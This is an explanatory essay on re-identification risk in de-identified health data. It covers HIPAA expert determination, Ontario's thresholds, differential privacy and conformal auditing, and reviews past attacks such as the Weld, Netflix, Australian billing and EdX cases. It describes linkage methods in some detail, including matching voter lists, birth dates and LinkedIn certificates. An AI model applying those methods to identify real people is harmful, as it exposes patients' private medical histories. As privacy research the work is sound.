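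The precedents also come from a different calculation. A minimum count of 11 in a published table does not account for the chance that nobody will attack. If an expert sets P(attempt) at 0.2, a 0.09 limit allows a data risk of up to 0.45, so records in groups of three would pass (0.2 × 0.33 = 0.07). A hospital told that the data meet "the 0.09 standard" might reasonably, but wrongly, assume that every record has at least ten lookalikes.

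*10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022), a paper on minimum counts in tables, found that measures such as clearer guidance on what to publish can reduce risk more effectively than raising the minimum.

### A worked example

Suppose the village clinic wants to send its ten records to a university team. The expert uses the maximum prosecutor risk and a limit of 0.09.

| Data | Highest risk in the data | P(attempt) | Result | Verdict |
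|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Fail |
| Groups of 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | Pass |
| Groups of 5 and 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | Fail |

The original data fail because of the two men in their seventies. The expert merges them with the men in their sixties to form a group of five men aged 60 to 79, and the data pass.

A colleague then reviews the file and disagrees with the expert's ratings of the university team. The expert rated the team's controls as medium and its motive and capacity as low, which gives 0.2 in Ontario's table. The colleague rates its controls as low and its motive and capacity as medium, which gives 0.5, so the same ten records now fail.

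The verdict changes when P(attempt) passes 0.45. The expert can count the records in each group, but nobody has measured how often a team like this one tries to identify patients. IPC Ontario presented its values as a guideline for estimates and gave no attack frequencies to support them. A certificate would be more useful if it stated the 0.45 threshold as well as the verdict, because readers could then decide whether the recipient's P(attempt) was likely to be below it.

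The choice of measure can also change whether the data pass. The original groups have an average risk of 0.3, or 0.06 after multiplying by 0.2. They would pass without any merging if the expert used a strict average with a cap of 0.5, but not with the usual cap of 0.33. The result also depends on how common the patients' condition is. If it affects one person in 100, the 0.2 is replaced by 0.78, the chance that an analyst knows someone with the condition, and even the merged data fail, with a risk of 0.16.

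### Objections to the numbers

Palisson objects to the assumption that someone will certainly attack any public data set, since a file on the vaccination of olive pickers in Provence in the 1950s would attract far less interest than one on terminal cancer among heads of state. The objection is correct, but the assumption errs on the side of protecting patients. The estimates for known recipients are more worrying because they can be wrong in either direction.

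Palisson calls those estimates absurd. If weak controls and a barely motivated recipient meant a 0.4 chance of an attack, four in ten such releases would be attacked. The table also mixes the chance that someone tries, which depends on the person's motives and what the data contain, with the chance that they succeed, which depends more on skill and security. The formula already has a separate factor for success, so an expert could count the same skill twice.

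Sondeck and Laurent (2025), in *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk*, criticize journalist risk because calculating F requires the expert to guess which outside data the attacker has. They also argue that a risk measure should include how much harm identification would do, since revealing that someone had a cold matters less than revealing that they have HIV.

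Ontario's guidelines account for harm in the threshold rather than in the risk. Palisson considers this a comparison of unlike things. The approach is reasonable in principle, because people can sensibly demand a lower probability for a worse outcome, but the thresholds hardly vary. The limit is 0.09 for the least sensitive data and 0.05 for the most sensitive, so the guidelines in effect treat the worst disclosure as only 1.8 times as bad as the mildest.

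### Differential privacy

k-anonymity is a property of a finished table. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the procedure that produces an output, and the procedure has to include some randomness.

Call the procedure M. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outputs. M is ε-differentially private if

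Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the data holder chooses. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to about 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose an HIV clinic wants to publish how many patients it has. It can add random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. The likelihood of publishing x when the true count is c is then proportional to e^(−ε|x − c|). Removing one patient changes c by 1, so the distance between x and c changes by at most 1 and the likelihood changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

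The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, even if they know the name of every other patient or buy a new database ten years later. The expert therefore does not have to list quasi-identifiers or guess which registers the attacker has. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbor attends the clinic. The published count can raise that estimate to at most about 1.1% if ε is 0.1, or about 2.7% if ε is 1. The guarantee can also cover everything a person contributed, whereas Ontario's method, as Palisson notes, assumes one row per person.

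Differential privacy also lets an expert add up the risk from several releases, a property called composition. If one output has a guarantee of ε₁ and another has ε₂, the two together have a guarantee of at most ε₁ + ε₂, because the factors e^ε₁ and e^ε₂ multiply. The clinic can set a total "privacy budget" and stop publishing when it runs out. K-anonymity provides no such bound for two files together, so an expert has to work out separately whether anyone could join them.

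Adding noise makes the published statistics less accurate. With Laplace noise, a count is wrong by 1/ε on average. If ε is 0.1, the average error is 10, which hardly matters for a count of 50,000 patients but makes a count of 12 useless. If the clinic divides that ε equally among 100 counts that could each include the same patient, each count gets an ε of 0.001 and an average error of 1,000. More sophisticated methods can reduce the error, but it remains difficult to give accurate counts for small groups or accurate answers to many questions. A researcher who needs actual patient records would usually get noisy statistics or artificial records instead.

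The guarantee also does not prevent people from learning general facts. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about a smoker who did not take part.

The mathematics also does not determine which ε is acceptable. The US Census Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data from the 2020 census, using a slightly relaxed version of the definition. That allows someone's odds to rise by a factor of e^19.61, or about 328 million. Such a guarantee provides very little assurance by itself, although the inequality describes the worst case and the actual protection may be much better. A HIPAA expert also could not compare ε directly with 0.09, because ε limits how much an attacker can learn from the release and is not a probability of identification.

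### Conformal privacy auditing

Much medical information is in text, such as discharge letters, where there are no columns to compare. An expert can test such a document by simulating an attack on it, but the success rate in one test does not show how the attack would do on other documents. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, try to attach a statistical guarantee to the simulation. Their method works as follows:

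1. The auditor chooses a pool of named candidates, a simulated attacker, such as a search program or a language model, and the information the attacker may use.
2. The attacker tries to match a set of test documents to the candidates and gives each candidate a probability. The auditor knows the right answers.
3. For each test document, the auditor adds the probability of the right person to those of everyone ranked higher. A low total usually means that the attacker ranked the right person near the top.
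4. The auditor sorts the totals and chooses a cutoff. For 95% confidence with 100 test documents, the cutoff is the 96th smallest total.
5. For a new document, the auditor lists every candidate whose total is no higher than the cutoff.

The list will contain the right person at least 95% of the time, even if the attacker's probabilities are inaccurate. When a new document's total is ranked with those of the 100 test documents, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions, so the chance that it is among the lowest 96 is just over 95%.

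This reasoning assumes that the new document comes from the same kind of source as the test documents, that the right person is in the pool, and that the attacker uses the same methods and information as in the test.

The results depended heavily on what the attacker knew. In a set of 1,268 court cases, an attacker with only basic metadata about each case typically could not rule out any of the 1,268 candidates. An attacker with keywords from the cases could typically narrow the list to one name. Protecting quasi-identifiers in the documents as well raised that to four names.

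Clues extracted by language models sometimes shortened the list of possible matches. In a test on 500 short biographies with 1,000 candidates, clues from a small Llama model cut the typical list from 264 names to 189, but clues from a Qwen model made almost no difference. Clues from the more powerful GPT-5 did not shorten the lists in a separate test on descriptions of fictional and moderately famous people.

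A long list of possible names does not mean that a document is safe. In the biography test without a language model, the typical list had 264 names, yet the attacker's first guess was right 36% of the time. In a k-anonymous table, a matching group of 264 would mean a risk of 0.4%, because nothing distinguishes the records. Here the attacker considers one name the most likely, and the others are included so that the list still contains the right person in harder cases. A patient would want a guarantee that the attacker cannot shorten the list, but this method only guarantees that the list is long enough to include the right person.

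Huang and colleagues warn that 1 divided by the length of the list is not a probability of identification. But they suggest that a hospital could withhold documents whose lists are too short, and compare this to Ontario's 0.09 threshold. They attribute that figure to the 2016 guidelines, which used 0.1. A hospital that followed this rule could release many biographies that the attacker identifies on the first guess.

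The confidence level creates another problem, because a higher level makes the same document look safer. For the court cases with protected quasi-identifiers, the typical list had 19 names at 99% confidence, four at 95% and one at 90%. If the hospital required at least 11 names, the typical document would pass at 99% and fail at 95%. A hospital would therefore have to set the level before seeing the results.

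Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They set a cutoff for blog posts using an attacker who had ten other posts by each author, then applied it to an attacker who had only one. The resulting lists of candidates contained the right author 83.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%. In another test, they saved computing time by considering only the 50 most likely candidates. This left out the right person in 16% of cases, which no cutoff could correct.

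They therefore recommend testing several plausible attackers and repeating the audit whenever the attackers' tools, the outside information or the release method changes. The audit gives no assurance against attacks it does not simulate.

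## What the record of re-identification attacks shows

The most direct way to test whether a limit such as 0.09 protects patients is to try to identify them. Since 1997, researchers and journalists have identified people in records from hospitals, a search engine and a film rental service. In the best-known cases, no expert had approved the data under a recognized standard, so these cases are weak evidence about expert determination. There have been fewer attempts on data that met a standard, and most identified few people or nobody.

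### Governor Weld's hospital record

The Group Insurance Commission buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. In the 1990s it held data on about 135,000 employees and family members, with nearly a hundred details for each medical visit. It removed names and addresses and believed this made the data anonymous. *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that the commission gave a copy to researchers and sold one to industry.

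Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. The list and the medical data both gave ZIP code, birth date and sex. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney used the match to find his diagnoses and prescriptions, and sent them to his office.

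Governor Weld had assured the public that the commission had protected patients by deleting identifiers. His assurance was not a statistical finding, and the data still contained full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor would later forbid.

The match to Weld's medical record was less certain than it looked. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the voter list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so an unregistered man with the same birthday could have lived in Weld's ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 there, and Barth-Jones calculates a 62% chance that none of the others shared Weld's birthday.

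That calculation treats all the other men as unchecked, although the voter list had already ruled out those who were registered. Barth-Jones estimates that 35% of the city's voting-age residents were missing from the list. If 35% of the 174 men were missing too, about 61 remained unchecked, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birthday was about 85%. An unregistered man with Weld's birthday would have caused confusion only if he was in the insurance data.

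Barth-Jones's stronger point is that Weld's hospital stay was in the news, unlike most patients' stays. Weld collapsed on stage at a college graduation in May 1996, and newspapers reported which hospital treated him, what tests he had and when he went home. Anyone who had read those stories could have found his record without the voter list.

This makes Weld an unusual patient, but other patients also have acquaintances who know when they were in the hospital. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, a 2022 review, notes that finding a known person's record is easier than identifying the person a given record describes. An attacker with a target in mind has usually collected some facts about that person already. Barth-Jones roughly estimates that 29,000 Cambridge residents would have been at plausible risk from the voter list if they had also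 been in the hospital data.

### AOL and Netflix

In 2006, AOL published three months of web searches by more than half a million users. It had replaced their names with code numbers but left the searches as the users typed them. *New York Times* reporters identified one user, who confirmed it. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) reports that her searches included her town and her own name. AOL's chief technology officer left after the story appeared, and the company dismissed the person responsible for the release.

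Netflix published the film ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, with their names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) compared these ratings with reviews that people had posted under their own names on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). Few people rate the same set of films, so the overlap between two lists can identify a single subscriber, even if some of the dates or ratings are wrong. The researchers could use the matched records to infer political preferences that the subscribers had not made public.

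Writers have reported very different success rates for this attack:

- FPF's *Making Perfect De-Identification the Enemy of Good De-Identification*, a post by a privacy think tank, reports that the researchers identified two of 480,189 subscribers, or 0.0004%, and compares this to the odds of being struck by lightning.
- El Emam and colleagues list the result as two out of 50, or 4%, which counts only the IMDb users whose ratings the researchers tried to match.
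- Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, cite the original study's finding that someone who knows a little about a subscriber's tastes has a chance of more than 80% of finding that subscriber's record.

The 0.0004% figure is misleading as a measure of risk because the researchers never tried to identify the other 480,000 subscribers. The 80% figure is more relevant to a subscriber worried about a curious colleague, since it is close to prosecutor risk, the chance of finding someone the attacker knows is in the data.

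### Washington State's hospital data

Washington State charged $50 for a file of nearly every hospital stay in the state. The 2011 edition had 648,384 records with 88 fields each, including the patient's five-digit ZIP code, age in years and months, hospital, month of discharge, diagnoses and bill. The file did not include names, and *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether newspaper stories could supply the names.

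Sweeney searched for 2011 stories in Washington newspapers about people who had gone to the hospital, mostly after car crashes and assaults. The stories usually gave a name, an age, a town and the date and nature of the incident. After discarding people treated in other states, Sweeney had 81 subjects. She used an online public records service to help fill in birth dates and ZIP codes. For 35 of the 81 (43%), exactly one hospital record matched. A reporter contacted patients to verify the matches.

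A match could reveal much more than the newspaper had reported. One record of a motorcycle accident listed a fractured pelvis, acute kidney failure and a bill of $71,708. Sweeney warns that such records can also show alcohol or drug dependency, and that an employer or lender often knows as much about someone's hospital visit as a newspaper does.

Only the state vouched for this file. HIPAA does not cover data that state law requires hospitals to report to the state, so Washington did not have to meet either of HIPAA's standards. *Risks to Patient Privacy*, a later study of Maine and Vermont, cites a 2013 survey that found that 33 states sold or shared hospital data and only three of them met HIPAA's standards. Sweeney writes in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that Washington afterwards restricted the fields she had used.

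### The Australian billing records

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health put the medical and pharmaceutical bills of about 2.9 million people online. The data covered a 10% sample of the population from 1984 to 2014. The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017), in *Health Data in an Open World*, describe two failures. In September 2016 they worked out how the department had encrypted the doctors' numbers, then decrypted them. The department took the file offline, but this could not delete copies people had already downloaded. The team then showed that someone could identify patients without breaking any encryption, by comparing the bills with facts from news stories and Wikipedia.

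Dates of childbirth were especially revealing. Vanessa Teague first searched for her own record among the 17,310 women in the file who were born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had children born in the same years as her two, and 23 of those lived in her home state. None of the 23 matched her children's exact birth dates, even allowing for the two-week shift, so she was not in the sample. More than 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique pattern of births. If the department had shifted dates by up to 90 days, which would have ruined many medical studies, more than 9,000 would still have been unique.

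The team ran 43 searches for well-known people, using facts such as births, sports injuries and operations, and found seven unique matches. It judged that three or four were probably right, which is about as many as one would expect, because a 10% sample should include only about four of 43 people. Some of the seven were therefore probably strangers with similar histories. The team had already found one such stranger, whose record of a tuberculosis test seemed to fit a senator until national billing statistics showed that four people of about that age in the state had taken the test at about that time.

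The sampling therefore protected people mainly by leaving 90% of them out. Those in the file seem to have been easy to identify if an attacker knew a few dates.

The health minister defended the release, reportedly saying that no patient information had been compromised. The privacy commissioner's office found that patients were "not reasonably identifiable for the purposes of the Privacy Act", according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), a later paper by the same team. This finding shows that an official can vouch for data under a legal test even after researchers have re-identified people in them, though it was not an expert determination made before the release. The government also proposed making it a crime to re-identify its published data, but the bill failed.

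### Attacks on data that met a standard

El Emam and colleagues screened about 1,500 articles and found 14 attacks, published by October 2010, that actually identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, or 34% in attacks on health data. Both averages have very wide margins of error, and the 95% confidence interval for health data runs from 0 to 74%, partly because the results varied so much between studies. In one court case, an expert witness identified 18 of 20 cancer patients, while the Weld case produced a single match among 135,000 people.

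Only two of the 14 attacks were on data that the reviewers considered properly de-identified. One was a test of Safe Harbor that HHS commissioned from Kwok and Lafky, who compared about 15,000 hospital admission records with a marketing company's file of 30,000 people. They found 20 apparent matches, of which two were correct, according to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*. An attacker who could not check the matches would not have known which two were correct. The correct matches made up 0.013% of the hospital records.

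The test shows that a company using only that list could have identified few of these patients. It did not cover a neighbor who knew a patient's illness or a company with more detailed data.

The other attack comes closer to a test of expert judgment. A team of statisticians had studied a sample of census records and documented that the risk of re-identification was very low. Researchers in Britain then matched the sample with records from a household survey. They found 219 unique matches, and the national statistics office, which had the names, confirmed eight. Neither file contained names, so the matching alone did not reveal any. The review could not give a success rate because it was unclear how many records the researchers could have matched.

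The reviewers concluded that the evidence was "insufficient to draw conclusions about the efficacy of de-identification methods". People who cite the 0.013% figure as proof that de-identification works often leave out this conclusion. The reviewers also had a commercial interest in the subject. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a de-identification company, and that all four reviewers did paid consulting in the field.

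Statistical estimates also favor Safe Harbor. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) uses census figures to estimate how many people in each state an attacker could single out, given a complete list of the state's residents with names and demographic details.

| Data released | Details available for matching | Share of a state's people who are unique |
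|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Year of birth, sex, race | 0.01% to 0.25% |
| Limited data set | Date of birth, sex, race, county | 10% to 60% |

By this measure, Safe Harbor reduces the number of unique people at least 40-fold in every state. The estimated risk fell further in many states when Benitez and Malin replaced the complete list with the voter lists that states sell. Each identification cost between $0 and $17,000, depending on the state.

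Assuming a complete list makes the estimates too high. But the model leaves out diagnoses, treatments and the three-digit ZIP codes that Safe Harbor often allows, so the estimates are too low for an attacker who knows these details. Even 0.25% of a state of ten million is 25,000 people.

Details other than demographics can greatly increase the risk of re-identification. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues took data from an environmental health study that met Safe Harbor and linked both demographic and other fields to outside sources. They correctly identified about 25% of the records in one subset, nearly 2,000 times the 0.013% rate in Kwok and Lafky's test, although both datasets met Safe Harbor. The 25% rate applies only to that subset, but it rules out treating 0.013% as the risk of Safe Harbor data in general.

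### The Heritage Health Prize

The clearest public test of an expert's judgment on US health data came from the Heritage Health Prize, which offered $3 million for the best method of predicting patients' future hospital stays from their past insurance claims. El Emam's team de-identified the claims and estimated a 0.84% probability of identifying a patient. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, the team's account of the work, describes attacks the team considered. For example, someone might try to match patients with California's voter list, so the team gave ages only in ten-year bands.

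Before releasing the data, the organizers hired Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers behind the Netflix attack, to try to re-identify the patients. Narayanan reported that up to 12.5% of them could be vulnerable, about 15 times El Emam's figure. The two experts had the same data but made different assumptions about what an attacker would know.

El Emam's team assumed that the attacker would not know the order of events, such as whether a patient's heart attack came before a broken arm. Narayanan thought this unrealistic because a friend would know the order, so he assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit. But the 12.5% figure also depends on the attacker knowing seven of the patient's diagnosis codes. About a quarter of the patients had seven or more codes, and an attacker who knew seven could single out about half of those patients.

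El Emam and Arbuckle, in *De-Identification*, reply that most patients do not know so many of their own codes, and that anyone who did would have little left to learn from the data. They also compared the data with California's inpatient records and found very few matches. Contestants had to accept terms of use, which added some legal protection.

Narayanan did not identify any patients, and the organizers released the data. Narayanan and Felten write that El Emam's team did as well as anyone could have for a public release. They attribute the lack of identifications partly to luck, because no large public database of medical histories seemed to exist at the time. If one appeared later, the same data would become riskier.

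The failed attack supports the expert's conclusion but doesn't confirm the 0.84% figure, because the result is also consistent with Narayanan's 12.5% for a much better-informed attacker. A reader of the certificate would need to know which attacker the figure applies to.

Sorting the attacks by the kind of approval behind each release shows how little evidence there is about experts:

| Data | Who or what supported the release | People identified | Type of release |
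|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts insurance claims | Insurance commission and governor | 1 | Uncertified, before the Privacy Rule |
| AOL searches | AOL | 1 | Uncertified |
| Netflix ratings | Netflix | 2 | Uncertified |
| Washington hospital stays | The state | 35 | Uncertified, exempt from HIPAA |
| Australian medical bills | Health department; officials later defended it | 3 or 4, probably | Uncertified |
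| Kwok and Lafky's hospital admissions | HIPAA's list of identifiers | 2 | Safe Harbor |
| Environmental health study | HIPAA's list of identifiers | About 25% of a subset | Safe Harbor |
| British census sample | Team of statisticians | 8 confirmed matches, without names | Expert-approved, outside HIPAA |
| Heritage Health Prize claims | El Emam's team | 0 | Expert-approved |

### The dispute over what the attacks prove

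In June 2014, Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's privacy commissioner, and Daniel Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), published a white paper defending de-identification. Their summary, ITIF's *Setting the Record Straight* (2014), argues that commentators had exaggerated the findings of re-identification research. It warns that such exaggeration could discourage organizations from sharing useful data or persuade them that de-identification was a waste of time.

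In *De-identification Protocols*, Cavoukian and El Emam (2014) argued that the data in the famous attacks had not been properly de-identified. The Massachusetts data kept full birth dates and ZIP codes, AOL did not alter the searches, and Washington's file met neither HIPAA standard. They also recalculated the Washington result as 35 identifications out of about 600,000 records, or 0.0058%. This figure has the same flaw as the 0.0004% figure for Netflix, because it divides by all the records in the file when Sweeney looked for only 81 people.

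Defenders of de-identification are right that the famous data sets were poorly protected, so these cases cannot show that HIPAA's standards fail. But their argument is easier to apply to Safe Harbor than to expert determination. Anyone can check a file against the list of 18 identifiers before an attack. No list defines a proper expert determination, so a defender could blame any successful attack on bad work by the expert. The claim that proper de-identification works would then be true by definition.

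Narayanan and Felten responded to the white paper in July 2014, writing that there was "no evidence that de-identification works either in theory or in practice". They object mainly to the calculation of probabilities. The white paper reported that replacing a full birth date with a month and year cuts the share of people who are unique from 63% to 4.2%. Narayanan and Felten respond that the share rises when the attacker has more specific information. The expert who decides how much detail to release has no control over what other organizations will collect and sell.

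The problem is worse for data with many details about each person. Customers in the Netflix contest data had an average of 213 dated ratings each. Narayanan and Felten also cite a study of mobile phone records in which four random places and times were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. The two places were likely to be home and work, which an acquaintance would know. Making the locations less precise helped very little. Narayanan and Felten consider medical records similar if they contain enough detail about each patient.

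Nobody can repair a data release afterwards. A software company can send its users a correction, but people who have downloaded a risky data set have no reason to replace it with a less detailed one. For example, New York City published records of 173 million taxi trips, disguising the drivers' and cabs' numbers with a simple hash function. Someone reversed the codes, and the city could not take the records back.

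Castro replied in ITIF's *Meet the New "De-Identification Deniers"* (2014) that researchers regularly publish survey answers without names and that nobody seems to have identified the respondents in bulk. He regarded the taxi records as incompetently de-identified. That is fair about the hash function, a mistake that HHS's guidance warns against and a competent expert should have caught. But Narayanan and Felten's point was that fixing the codes would still leave detailed records of people's journeys.

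El Emam and Arbuckle objected to drawing conclusions from a single successful attack, writing that lightning striking one person in a city does not mean it will strike everyone else. Narayanan and Felten compared a successful attack to a video of someone breaking into a car, which would worry every owner of the same model. Which comparison fits depends on the data. Nearly every Netflix customer had a distinctive list of films, so a method that identified one customer could identify others if the attacker knew their tastes. Weld's hospital stay, however, was exceptionally easy to find because he was famous.

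Part of the disagreement is about what it means for de-identification to "work". Barth-Jones, in a column summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks whether it has to guarantee privacy absolutely or only reduce risk greatly, as door locks and seatbelts do. HIPAA accepts a very small risk, so the lack of a guarantee is not an objection to a HIPAA certificate. Narayanan and Felten's criticism of the probabilities is more serious, because an expert who cannot estimate the risk cannot honestly conclude that it is very small.

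The dispute was also mostly about public releases. FPF points out that organizations often share data under contracts and security controls, which an attacker has to get past before trying to identify anyone. Narayanan and Felten treat such restrictions as a necessary safeguard where de-identification is likely to fail, whereas El Emam and Arbuckle count them as part of de-identification. Both sides would be more comfortable with a file kept on a secure server than with the same file posted on a website.

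More recent research has not settled the matter. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relies on the 2011 review and the one low success rate it reports for health data de-identified to a standard. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* describes a new attack that combines the codes linking a patient's records with the demographic details released with them. The attack identified under 1% of people in most populations smaller than five million, but the rate can exceed 10% to 20% in country-sized populations. Researchers have also attacked course records from edX, an online education provider, and US Census tables, and have used language models to identify people from text.

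### Why nobody can calculate a failure rate

A hospital that relies on an expert's determination cannot calculate how often such determinations are wrong. Experts do not have to file their determinations anywhere, so no one knows how many they have made or how many were wrong.

Attackers who profit from identifying people have reason to keep it secret. Culnane and colleagues describe how an Australian health insurer could have used the billing records. The insurer already knows roughly what its customers' treatment cost each year. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of government medical payments that was unique in the file. The insurer could match these totals with its own accounts and learn about decades of treatment. It could even match the records with names removed, delete the government file and apply the results to its customers later,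 and the patients would probably never find out.

Sweeney found no reported privacy violations from any state's hospital database, but noted that it was unclear how anyone would report one. Most patients do not know these databases exist, so someone who lost a job or a loan because of one could hardly trace the cause. In an often-repeated story, a banker matched a cancer registry with his bank's borrowers, but Sweeney does not vouch for it and El Emam and colleagues call it an anecdote.

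The published attacks are not a fair sample either. Researchers made 11 of the 14 attacks in the 2011 review, mostly to demonstrate or evaluate a risk, and they naturally chose data they had some hope of breaking. Failed attacks are less interesting to journals, which would make the published success rates too high. But Narayanan and Felten say that reviewers also reject successful attacks for being too simple, and some organizations may prefer not to reveal that their data were unsafe. El Emam and colleagues calculated that a plausible number of unpublished studies could move their average significantly in either direction. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* reports a newer search of the literature, up to November 2024, but that search still depends on what researchers chose to publish.

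It is also hard to say when a certificate is wrong. An expert who certifies a 1% risk for each of 10,000 patients has allowed for about 100 correct identifications, so finding one patient does not refute the certificate. If the expert assumes a 20% chance of an attack, a risk limit of 0.09 can allow 45% of the patients to be identified when an attack does happen. The patients would see this as a disaster, but the expert could say that the calculation was correct and an unlikely event had happened.

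Auditors could measure how often certification fails by choosing certified data sets at random, hiring skilled attackers and checking their matches against the real names. They would have to decide in advance how many correct matches counted as a failure. If none of 100 randomly chosen data sets failed, the auditors could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3%, at least for attackers with the same skills and outside information. HIPAA does not require any such attacks, though the Heritage organizers paid for one on a single data set that they chose themselves.

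## How a competent determination can fail

Nobody can calculate how often expert determinations fail, but individual cases show how careful experts go wrong. Two well-documented cases are a file on online students and the tables of the 2010 US census. HIPAA applied to neither, but in both cases qualified people studied the data, used methods their profession accepted and approved the release.

### The EdX student file

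Harvard and MIT offer online courses through a platform called EdX. To let outside researchers study how people learn online, they prepared a public file on the 597,692 people who had registered for 17 courses. The file gave each student's country and, if the student had supplied them, gender, year of birth and level of education. For each course, it showed whether the student had enrolled, how many forum messages they had posted, their grade and whether they had earned a certificate.

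The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) restricts the release of such records. Harvard professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the work, and the universities' lawyers guided it. The team chose 5-anonymity, so that every student would share certain details with at least four others. It took the number from Department of Education guidance, which called groups of three the absolute minimum and suggested five or ten for more protection. The team left out about 121,000 students and published the records of the other 476,532. It documented its methods and its finding of a "low probability" of re-identification.

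Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that the file protected students much less than 5-anonymity suggests. The team had made students match on 17 separate sets of details, rather than on all their details at once. One set was the list of courses a student had taken. Each of the other 16 covered a single course and consisted of gender, year of birth, country, enrollment in that course and number of forum posts in it.

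Suppose an Italian woman born in 1986 is one of five such women who posted twice in a history course and one of five who posted seven times in a biology course. Each group is large enough to protect her on its own. But if she is the only woman in both groups, anyone who knows both of her post counts can pick out her record. This is a failure of composition, in which protections that work separately fail when combined.

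When Cohen combined all 17 sets, 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique and 15.3% were in groups smaller than five. The team had never claimed 5-anonymity for the combination. But it had accepted that each detail might be public and gave no reason to think an attacker would know only one set at a time.

Blank entries make these counts harder to interpret. About 15% of the records lacked a gender, year of birth or level of education because the student had not given one. The Italian woman's own record might therefore have no gender, and an attacker could mistake someone else's record for hers. Cohen counted again, treating every blank as a possible match for any value, and found that 9,125 students (1.9%) were still unique. The count fell because students had skipped questions, not because of anything the team did.

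Few attackers would know everything in the 17 sets. Cohen therefore also counted how many students were unique to three kinds of people who might plausibly look for someone:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | Unique students | Still unique after allowing for blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance | Gender, year of birth, country, courses taken | 31,797 | 7,108 |
| Employer | Gender, year of birth, country, education, certificates earned | 5,542 | 732 |
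| Classmate | Number of forum posts in each course | 120 | 120 |

The 5,542 students an employer could identify are about a third of the 16,224 who had earned any certificate. Only 120 students were identifiable to a classmate, but 20 students in the file had enrolled in all 16 published courses and could have counted everyone's posts. Most attackers would not need to be enrolled in all 16. Each of the 120 students was identifiable to between 23 and 70 classmates.

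Cohen then tried the employer's attack. People often list their EdX certificates on LinkedIn, and Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to its search tools for recruiters. Of 135 students who could be singled out by their certificates and at most one other detail, three matched a LinkedIn profile. All three had failed to complete at least one course, which an applicant might not want an employer to know.

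The ethics board at Cohen's university did not allow contact with the three students, so nobody has confirmed the matches. Cohen was 90% to 95% confident in them. Most of the doubt came from having to guess ages and locations from profile details such as the year someone started college. Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted version after Cohen reported the problem.

Three out of 135, about 2%, is not a failure rate for the file, because Cohen chose students who were easy to single out and the search could succeed only if a student had a visible profile that listed the certificates.

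### Whether EdX met the HIPAA standard

El Emam and colleagues argued in their 2011 review that successful attacks mostly involved data that nobody had properly de-identified. Cohen offers the EdX release as a counterexample. The EdX team had the expertise that HIPAA requires and published its analysis. Cohen therefore holds that the release arguably met the HIPAA standard, and that the main difference is between a "low" risk and the "very small" one that HIPAA requires.

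The difference in law matters more than that difference in wording. FERPA's test is whether someone could identify a student with reasonable certainty, and it excludes attackers who have personal knowledge of the circumstances. A HIPAA expert would have had to consider LinkedIn, because it is reasonably available to anyone who downloads a public file. The EdX file might therefore have failed a HIPAA analysis. Because the file was never meant to meet that standard, the case is stronger evidence about what qualified people overlook than about HIPAA.

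A better expert would probably have avoided the mistake that made Cohen's LinkedIn search possible. The team left certificates and level of education out of all 17 sets, although people routinely publish both. At the time, edX and LinkedIn were working together to let users display certificates on their profiles.

The team could also have detected the composition failure before publishing by counting records in the file, as Cohen later did. Correcting it would have been much harder, because a student's pattern of courses and forum posts is distinctive, like a Netflix customer's list of films. To make every student match four others on the whole pattern, the team would have had to remove much of what researchers wanted to study.

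### Failure by later processing

The file did not even achieve the 5-anonymity the team claimed. Each student was supposed to have the same list of courses as at least four others, but 245 students had a unique list and 753 were in groups smaller than five.

Cohen suspects that the order of the work caused this. The team first made the lists of courses match, then deleted some rows to make the sets for individual courses match too. Suppose five students took the same three courses, and the second step deleted two of the students because their years of birth were rare. The other three would then be in a group that was too small, even though their own records had not changed.

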